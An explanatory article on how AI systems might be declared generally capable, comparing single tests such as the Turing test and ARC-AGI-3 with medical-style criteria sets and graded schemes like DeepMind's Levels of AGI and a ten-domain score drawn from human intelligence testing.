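# Single thresholds and syndrome-style checklists for declaring general AI capability

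## What it means to declare that an AI system is generally capable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Most people in the field accept this definition but disagree about which tasks count, whose ability to compare against, and how broad the range must be. The disagreement starts to matter when somebody declares, publicly or formally, that a system has reached AGI or another named level of capability. Anyone who makes such a declaration needs a rule for telling when it is true. The rule can be a single test with a cut-off, or a checklist like those doctors use to diagnose a syndrome. Some researchers would rather give no verdict and report only how a system performs in each domain.

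### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, was the first person to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about future arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do essentially any industrial or military job that otherwise needs a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious. He also expected real systems to develop unevenly, take odd forms, and bypass human equivalence.

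Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates this to about 2002, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. In the book, published in 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished the field from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of "engineering general intelligence in the short term".

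Goertzel liked that the term "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he had reservations about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

The term "artificial general intelligence" spread among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains it as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" used to separate colleagues doing serious work from those wasting their time on games.

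The two founding definitions set different requirements. Gubrud's requires a machine that can replace a person in a job. The 2007 book's, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. A machine with a very large but fixed set of skills might meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's.

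Later definitions varied more widely. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind researchers proposed a ranked set of levels in 2023. Other definitions are based only on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. Common usage also stopped including physical skill. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

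Part of the confusion comes from conflating how general a system is with how well it performs. Musser separates the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Someone who cares mainly about generality can say that AGI arrived years ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford did in 2023. Someone who wants human-level or better performance in every area will say that it has not arrived yet.

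### Why anyone wants a yes or a no

People have at least three practical reasons for still wanting a date for AGI, although given all this it would be reasonable to stop asking for one. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

One purpose of declaring an AI system generally capable is communication, much as a diagnosis serves as shorthand in medicine. Dalal and Sivakumar (2009), in *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of psychiatric classification, give the example of a "moderate depressive episode", from which another doctor can learn that this is the patient's first episode, that there has been no mania, and that drugs did not cause it. "AGI" could be a similar shorthand if speakers and listeners shared a definition. At present, a listener learns little from the term until the speaker specifies which definition they mean. Burnell and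 colleagues blame the lack of a clear measure for people both underestimating and overselling current tools, and for policymakers' difficulty in writing sensible rules.

Forecasters also need a way to decide whether an AI system is general, since a prediction about when one will arrive has to be judged true or false. During 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus carried two such questions, each with its own criteria and about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. The median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. This gap of more than three years comes at least largely from the different criteria, and a headline that "forecasters expect AGI in" some year hides it. Metaculus also asks what employment, poverty and population will look like "five years after AGI", and nobody can settle those questions until someone has set a date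 for AGI's arrival.

The last reason is that a verdict can act as a trigger, a condition in a contract, pledge, framework or law that starts an obligation once it is met. Under terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent expert panel verified the declaration. That link has since ended. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and, when asked about a formal declaration, said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Tying obligations to AGI is even harder in public rules. Pei Wang of Temple University told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

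### Thresholds, checklists and profiles

A single threshold is one test, benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems) or quantity with one cut-off that decides whether a system counts as generally capable. The best-known example is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025, and the result barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

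A criteria set is a list of separately judged criteria plus a rule for combining the judgments into a verdict. Medicine uses many criteria sets because doctors often have to name a condition before they understand it. A syndrome is a group of signs that tend to occur together and that doctors diagnose as a unit, whether or not anyone knows of a common cause.

Metabolic syndrome is a clear example of a checklist definition. It covers five signs that raise the risk of heart disease and diabetes: a large waist, unhealthy blood fats, low HDL ("good") cholesterol, high blood pressure and high blood sugar. Several medical bodies have defined it, and Kassi, Pervanidou and colleagues (2011), in *Metabolic syndrome*, found no agreed mechanism behind it. The most widely accepted version requires any three of the five signs, with no single sign compulsory.

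A polythetic rule is one that any sufficient number of the listed criteria can satisfy. A rule requiring at least three of five signs can be met in 16 ways, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one sign in common. Making one item compulsory tightens the rule. For metabolic syndrome, the World Health Organization's 1998 definition required insulin resistance or a close substitute, plus two other signs, and the International Diabetes Federation's 2005 definition required a large waist. The American checklist for depression falls between these approaches. It requires five of nine symptoms, at least one of which must be sadness or loss of pleasure, as *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* sets out.

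Under a conjunctive rule, a candidate must satisfy every item on the list. For example, a learner driver who must pass both a theory test and a road test cannot make up for failing the road test with a high score on the theory test.

Compensatory scoring combines domain scores so that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, as a school average does. In 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety produced an "AGI score" of this kind from results in ten cognitive domains. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5, the best system the team tested, got 57%.

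A capability profile reports a system's score in each domain without combining the scores into a total. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of a sample of adults that the system outperforms. A profile is called jagged when the system is very strong in some domains and very weak in others.

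Any rule for declaring general capability can also be judged on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently different judges, or repeated tests, reach the same verdict. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same AI system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially a long one with many steps. Validity is how well a verdict reflects something real and predicts what it is supposed to predict. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but Mitchell points out that a machine with a good exam score may still be unable to do what a person with that score could do. Dalal and Sivakumar describe reliability as a ceiling for validity. A verdict that changes from one judge to the next cannot reflect much that is real, but judges can also agree on a verdict that isn't valid.

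Metabolic syndrome shows how hard it is to establish validity, even with decades of patient data. Kassi and colleagues cite about twice the rate of cardiovascular problems and about five times the risk of diabetes in people with the diagnosis. It is less clear whether the syndrome predicts more than its separate signs do. One report found that its risk exceeded the sum of theirs, while a large international study found that three signs together carried no more risk of coronary disease than diabetes or high blood pressure alone. The choice of definition also matters, because rival definitions pick out different people even though they mostly give similar numbers of patients in any one population.

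### One system, four verdicts

A small example shows the same thing happening to an AI system. Suppose testers score a system out of 100 in five domains. It gets 95 for general knowledge, 90 for mathematics, 85 for programming, 80 for interpreting images and 10 for learning new skills over time. The pass mark is 75.

| Rule | Working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single test in general knowledge | 95 is above 75 | Pass |
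| Any four of five domains | 95, 90, 85 and 80 are above 75 | Pass |
| All five domains | 10 is below 75 | Fail |
| Average of the five | 360 ÷ 5 = 72, below 75 | Fail |

Everyone in this example agrees on the scores, but the verdicts differ because the rules treat the 10 in learning differently. The single test covers another domain, so the 10 doesn't count, but the system would have failed if the testers had chosen learning. The four-of-five rule allows one failing score, however low, so the system would pass even with a 0 in learning. Under the all-five rule, the 10 alone makes the system fail, and the result changes only if that score rises to 75.

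The average differs from the other criteria because gains in any area can make up the shortfall. The system needs 15 more points in total to pass. The developer could raise learning from 10 to 25, which would still be a dismal score, or leave learning alone and add five points each to knowledge, mathematics and programming, where the system already did well.

Repeating the tests shows how reliable each verdict is. If the image score is 74 on the second run, the four-of-five verdict changes to a fail, although no one would say the system had meaningfully changed. The system passed the single test by 20 points, so that verdict would hold even if the score dropped much more.

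### Where the three positions part

Supporters of a single threshold believe that one well-chosen test or quantity, with a cut-off fixed in advance, can settle whether a system is generally capable. Supporters of criteria sets believe that general capability is evident in several abilities, which judges should assess separately before combining the results by a stated rule. Supporters of profiles believe that a verdict discards information people need, and that evaluators should publish the score for each domain without one.

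Much of this depends on whether general capability is one thing. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, which is the observation behind the g factor. If AI abilities rose and fell together like that, one good test could stand in for the rest. Agüera y Arcas argues for something close to this, saying that mastering language opens the way for a machine to do an indefinite range of other tasks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, and thinks some abilities trade off against each other. She notes that young children learn fast and plan badly for related reasons. The imaginary system above, with its 95 and its 10, is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on one test.

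If there are several abilities, somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. Choosing whether to require a pass on four of five abilities, require a pass on all five, or take an average means deciding which weaknesses to excuse. Rule-makers can use mathematics to work out what each rule does, but they still have to judge whether a system that barely learns should count as general.

Declaring an AI system generally capable also requires someone to judge whether it qualifies. An accountant can check a profit figure, but a list of cognitive criteria needs people willing to say whether each one is met, and a developer with a financial stake in the answer is a poor choice. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft provided for outside experts, and Scientific American asked how they would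 decide.

A contract or law that depends on whether an AI system is generally capable may need a single threshold that everyone can see. But the American and European diabetes associations jointly advised doctors to assess and treat every risk factor a patient has, regardless of whether the patient qualifies for a diagnosis of metabolic syndrome. The equivalent for AI would be to attach each obligation to the particular ability that makes it necessary, so that the debate over AGI could continue without legal effect.

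## The case for a single test or threshold

The simplest rule for declaring AGI is one test with one pass mark, published before any system takes it. Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, argues for such a rule in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. He complains that businesses promise AGI within a few quarters and justify the promise with a much lower standard than the public has in mind. He says some high-school students avoid certain fields because they expect AGI to make those fields pointless, and chief executives choose investments on similar assumptions. If someone else set the standard publicly, a company could not lower it. Ng would welcome a contest that every system failed, because it would reduce the hype.

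A fixed test also lets researchers compare systems across years. Those who ran the same puzzles in 2020 and 2024 could see how much the field had progressed, whereas two expert panels four years apart might have differed for reasons unrelated to the systems. A fixed test is also fairly cheap to run. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 depending on the settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

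A single task can also require many abilities at once. To run a shop for a week, a machine would have to understand customers, do arithmetic, plan orders and remember what it promised the day before, and a serious weakness in any of these could make it fail. Such a test works much like a conjunctive rule, which requires a machine to meet every criterion on a list, but nobody has to write the list.

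The cut-off can also be an amount of profit, such as $100 billion, or of computing power used in training, but both are only indirect evidence of what a system can do.

### Conversation, coffee and paid work

Turing based his test on a parlour game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing replaced one of them with a machine. He chose conversation because the interrogator can bring up almost any human activity, and his sample questions included a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a long addition and a chess problem. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

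In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had each interrogator hold two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and say after five minutes which was the person. They preregistered the study, assigned the machines at random and tested two separate groups of people. When they instructed GPT-4.5 to play a specific humanlike character, interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, only 23% of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

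Much of this success came from the character GPT-4.5 was told to play. Without that instruction, interrogators took it for the human only 36% of the time, although its underlying knowledge and reasoning were the same. Ng reports something similar from the Loebner Prize, a contest that put the Turing test into practice. Programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, and this may have mattered more than intelligence. The GPT-4.5 result is reliable enough, since it held in both groups of interrogators, but it partly measures how well the model plays a character.

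The coffee test, which Scientific American says people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The machine cannot pass through conversation alone. It must find the kitchen, recognise unfamiliar equipment, locate the coffee and deal with any obstacles. All of this is ordinary for a person, and the result is easy to check. But a system that could do every desk job would fail the test if it had no body, which is a strange result now that most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks.

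Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an employment test. Programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. OpenAI's later definition of AGI is similarly based on economically valuable work. The employment test directly measures something people care about, but somebody has to list the jobs, decide what counts as acceptable and choose the fraction that amounts to AGI. The list would also change with the economy.

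Ng's proposed Turing-AGI Test turns the employment test into a work assignment lasting several days, which a judge designs and keeps secret beforehand. The candidate, either a computer or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. The candidate might, for example, train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

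Ng fixes the procedure in advance but lets the judge choose the content in secret, so a system might pass with a judge who chose call-centre work and fail with one who chose bookkeeping. The obvious remedy is to use many judges and many jobs. The result is then a share of passes, and someone has to decide how large a share is enough, which is also the problem with Nilsson's proposal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviewed these proposals alongside many others and concluded that none has won general agreement.

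### Measuring how fast a system learns

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed in 2019 measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. With enough training data, developers can make a program skilled at any known task, as they had done for Go, but that program may be unable to learn anything else. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet later started with Mike Knoop, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

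Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's competition.

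AI systems did poorly on these puzzles for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) recounts that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, using models that continued to train during the test. In December 2024, Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% at its most expensive setting. Unlike earlier language models, o3 worked through a problem at length before answering. Chollet put the cost at about $30 a puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

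ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several steps or rules. People needed about five minutes for each, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier puzzles. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. By late December, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for less than $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the 2026 contest and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

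### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, depending on the game. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to experiment to learn what the keys do, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

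Each game has several levels. The first works as a tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers leave out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also aimed to design each level so that random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed tutorial levels to be easier.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. The designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The finished set has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models and 55 fully private games for the contest.

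The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

1. For each level, the testers rank the people who finished it by their number of actions and take the person in the middle as the human baseline.
2. They divide the baseline by the AI system's number of actions and square the result. With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level gets zero.
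3. They cap each level at 115%, so that a system that finds a two-move trick cannot lift its whole average. The foundation's paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but the official scorer applies it after squaring, as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on playing the games with visual tools, sets out.
4. They average the levels of a game, counting level 1 once, level 2 twice and so on. The result cannot exceed the share of levels finished, weighted in the same way.
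5. The final score is the plain average over all the games.

Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 1.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

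The weighted scores add up to 5.84 out of 15, so the system gets 39% for the game, although it finished four of the five levels. Most of the reduction comes from the squaring. A system that solved every level of every game with twice as many actions as people would score only 25%.

This single test averages scores across levels, so it shares a weakness of compensatory scoring. A perfect score does not show that the system matched people on every level. A system that took 7% fewer actions than the baseline on the first four levels could take almost a fifth more on the last and still get 100% for the game.

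### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model the foundation tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score by July 2026 was 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers between moves.

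ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game and can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the other harness, the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory.

OpenAI had pressed for this in July. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI blamed the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under that harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

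There is a fair case for either score. The people who set the human baseline could keep their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model whose reasoning is discarded after every move is at a disadvantage. On the other hand, the standard harness treats all companies alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Astra's scores varied far less with the adapter, ranging from 96.7% to 99.9% across reasoning-effort settings, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. At the highest effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

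Later models have scored higher, but the gap remains. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The table includes the other scores Faisal reported in December 2026.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
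| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score reported |

The choice of harness determines which model leads as well as which models pass. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score with an adapter. Companies are likely to quote the score that suits them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% and said that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that it has almost no room to score higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported the 62.7% alongside it.

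All this weakens the claim that nobody can reinterpret a fixed test afterwards. The foundation announced in advance that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human action efficiency across the private games. It also said in March that its official scores would not use special harnesses. By September it was reporting two official conditions, and Astra had reached human level in only one of them. If a contract had said "when a system beats ARC-AGI-3", the parties would now be disputing what "system" means. Still, this dispute is narrower than most arguments about AGI, because everyone accepts both numbers and knows exactly what caused the difference.

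### Training to the test

A published test also gives developers something to train for. In the crudest case, called contamination, test questions or answers get into a model's training data, and the model recalls answers instead of working them out. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened. Science News gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded its development and had access to the test data while developing o3, which then did well on it.

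Keeping the questions private prevents simple copying, but the ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers got around its first two tests in a subtler way, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After that, few of the private puzzles are really new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet matched the numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that.

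For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It ignores scores on the public games, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. A harness can also be tailored to particular games. With one built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In July, Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with their own harness and two Claude models, when the best verified score on the semi-private games was below 8%.

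Astra's scores come from the semi-private games, so this shortcut does not explain them. But keeping games private does not rule out practice on similar ones, and the foundation accepts a small risk that the semi-private games will leak when it tests companies' models over the internet.

Contest entries raise a related problem, because people build them for the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards, using an open model on modest hardware with no internet access. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices. Those choices are good engineering, but they make it hard to treat the score as a measure of the model's own generality. The same score from a general-purpose model with no special preparation would be much stronger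 evidence of generality.

Ng's answer is to have no fixed questions. Developers could still train their systems on office work in general, but this would do little harm. The closer a test is to what people want, the less it matters that developers train for it, since a system that had learned to do any remote job at short notice would be valuable whatever people called it. Solving coloured grids isn't valuable in itself, so a high score on them matters only if it is evidence of something else.

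### Whether a passed test settles anything

Critics of single tests can argue that no test was ever really the rule for declaring AGI, because people replace each one once a machine passes it. Machines passed the Turing test, and hardly anyone changed their mind about AGI. ARC-AGI-2 replaced ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 then replaced ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

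ARC Prize agrees with part of this. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. It called Astra a step change in capability but pointed out that the games are small and predictable and have definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, also found the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

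Defenders of the tests can reply that each replacement reflects something researchers have learned. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 without getting far on ARC-AGI-1, and the foundation says that models that answer without extended reasoning still do poorly on it in 2026. Then o3 did well, which was early evidence that reasoning models were a different kind of advance. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, but they found that once a leading model works out the rules, it is generally about as efficient as a person. They could not have learned this from a test they were free to reinterpret along the way.

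This is a good defence of the tests as scientific instruments, but it means giving up on using any one of them to declare AGI. A system that fails at games ordinary people can learn in minutes plainly lacks some human ability, but a system that passes has closed that gap and may still have others. The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which it describes as a moving target by definition. When Chollet reported o3's score, he drew the natural conclusion that AGI will be here once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is a serious criterion, but nobody can fix it in advance, and there is no obvious date when it would be met.

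A single test could support a declaration if its score reliably correlated with everything else people mean by general ability. The evidence for this is mixed. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News in early 2025 that "There's nothing about ARC that's general." José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, suspected that the original puzzles mainly tested image recognition, since older language models could solve similar ones when researchers described the grids in words. His objection has less force against ARC-AGI-3, because Claude Opus 4.6 could read the game screens well enough to win with the right harness. Recht's objection is harder to answer, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem in mathematics while scoring below 8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its low score was a poor guide to what it could do elsewhere. If the harness caused the low score,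 as OpenAI says, the score was also a poor guide to the model's ability at the games.

A threshold can still be useful without being a scientific truth. The law treats people as adults from their eighteenth birthday because everyone can check a birth date and has agreed to abide by the rule, even though nobody thinks people mature on that day. A test for AGI could work the same way if the parties specified the harness, gave the private questions to someone independent and accepted the result even if they later wished they had chosen another test. Ng seems willing to accept the result of his own test, since he would be glad to see a company that passed it claim to have achieved AGI. ARC Prize has refused to treat ARC-AGI-3 as a threshold for AGI.

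## The case for criteria sets and graded levels

General capability spans many kinds of tasks, and any one task tests only part of that range. Someone who looked only at GPT-5.6 Sol's mathematics, or only at its ARC-AGI-3 score, would have badly misjudged the model. A list of separate criteria guards against that mistake.

A list also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a machine fails to run a shop for a week, its developer may not know whether arithmetic, planning or memory was at fault. A separate test for each would show what to fix. Success at a broad task can also hide a weakness, because a system can use a strong ability to make up for a weak one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) gives this as a reason to test narrow abilities individually.

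Graded levels let people follow progress, whereas a yes-or-no verdict gives them nothing to report until the answer changes. The levels also let companies and regulators prepare for particular risks well before a system reaches the top one.

### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known graded scheme, Levels of AGI, in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares it to the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. Each level can have its own measurements, new risks and ways for people to work with the system.

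The scheme has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile |
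| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. Each level has a narrow version and a general one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI. Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) classifies the AI systems of about 2024 as only Emerging AGI by this standard. That label still contains the term AGI, so a company could have announced AGI in 2024 and cited the scheme in support.

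Morris and colleagues also set out six principles for defining AGI. The definition should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones, although *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that physical abilities still make a system more general under the scheme. A system should qualify once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, and the definition should describe a path with several stages rather than a single endpoint.

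The scheme grades autonomy, meaning how much a system does on its own, on a separate scale, so an Expert system might act only when asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a disputed claim, rates the scheme highly for being explicit about both generality and autonomy.

Classifying an actual system is harder. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 20th percentile on the other 40. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI, although it does worse than most skilled people on 40 tasks. If "most" means at least 80%, it isn't even Competent. The judges would also need to agree on the 100 tasks and find enough skilled people to compare the system against. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the scheme only partial credit here, because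 the method for turning percentiles into levels needs more detail and there is no formal procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks. The choice of tests and the certification of results also remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems in question.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing generality into only two levels, narrow and general. They propose five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) cites the same six principles but uses three levels instead of six, so people can evidently accept the principles and still disagree about the scale.

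### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to a procedure someone could carry out. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...", and they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and those into narrow abilities, such as scanning a complicated picture. Most major intelligence tests given one-to-one now follow it, at least implicitly.

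The framework has ten broad domains worth ten points each. Within a domain, the points are split among narrow abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what someone else knows or believes), one for planning and one for adaptation. In one theory-of-mind question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that are mouldy inside, and the model has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. One planning task is to arrange a 14-day trip through three cities with restrictions on flights and dates. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of seven out of ten.

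These are the full results for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adaptation |
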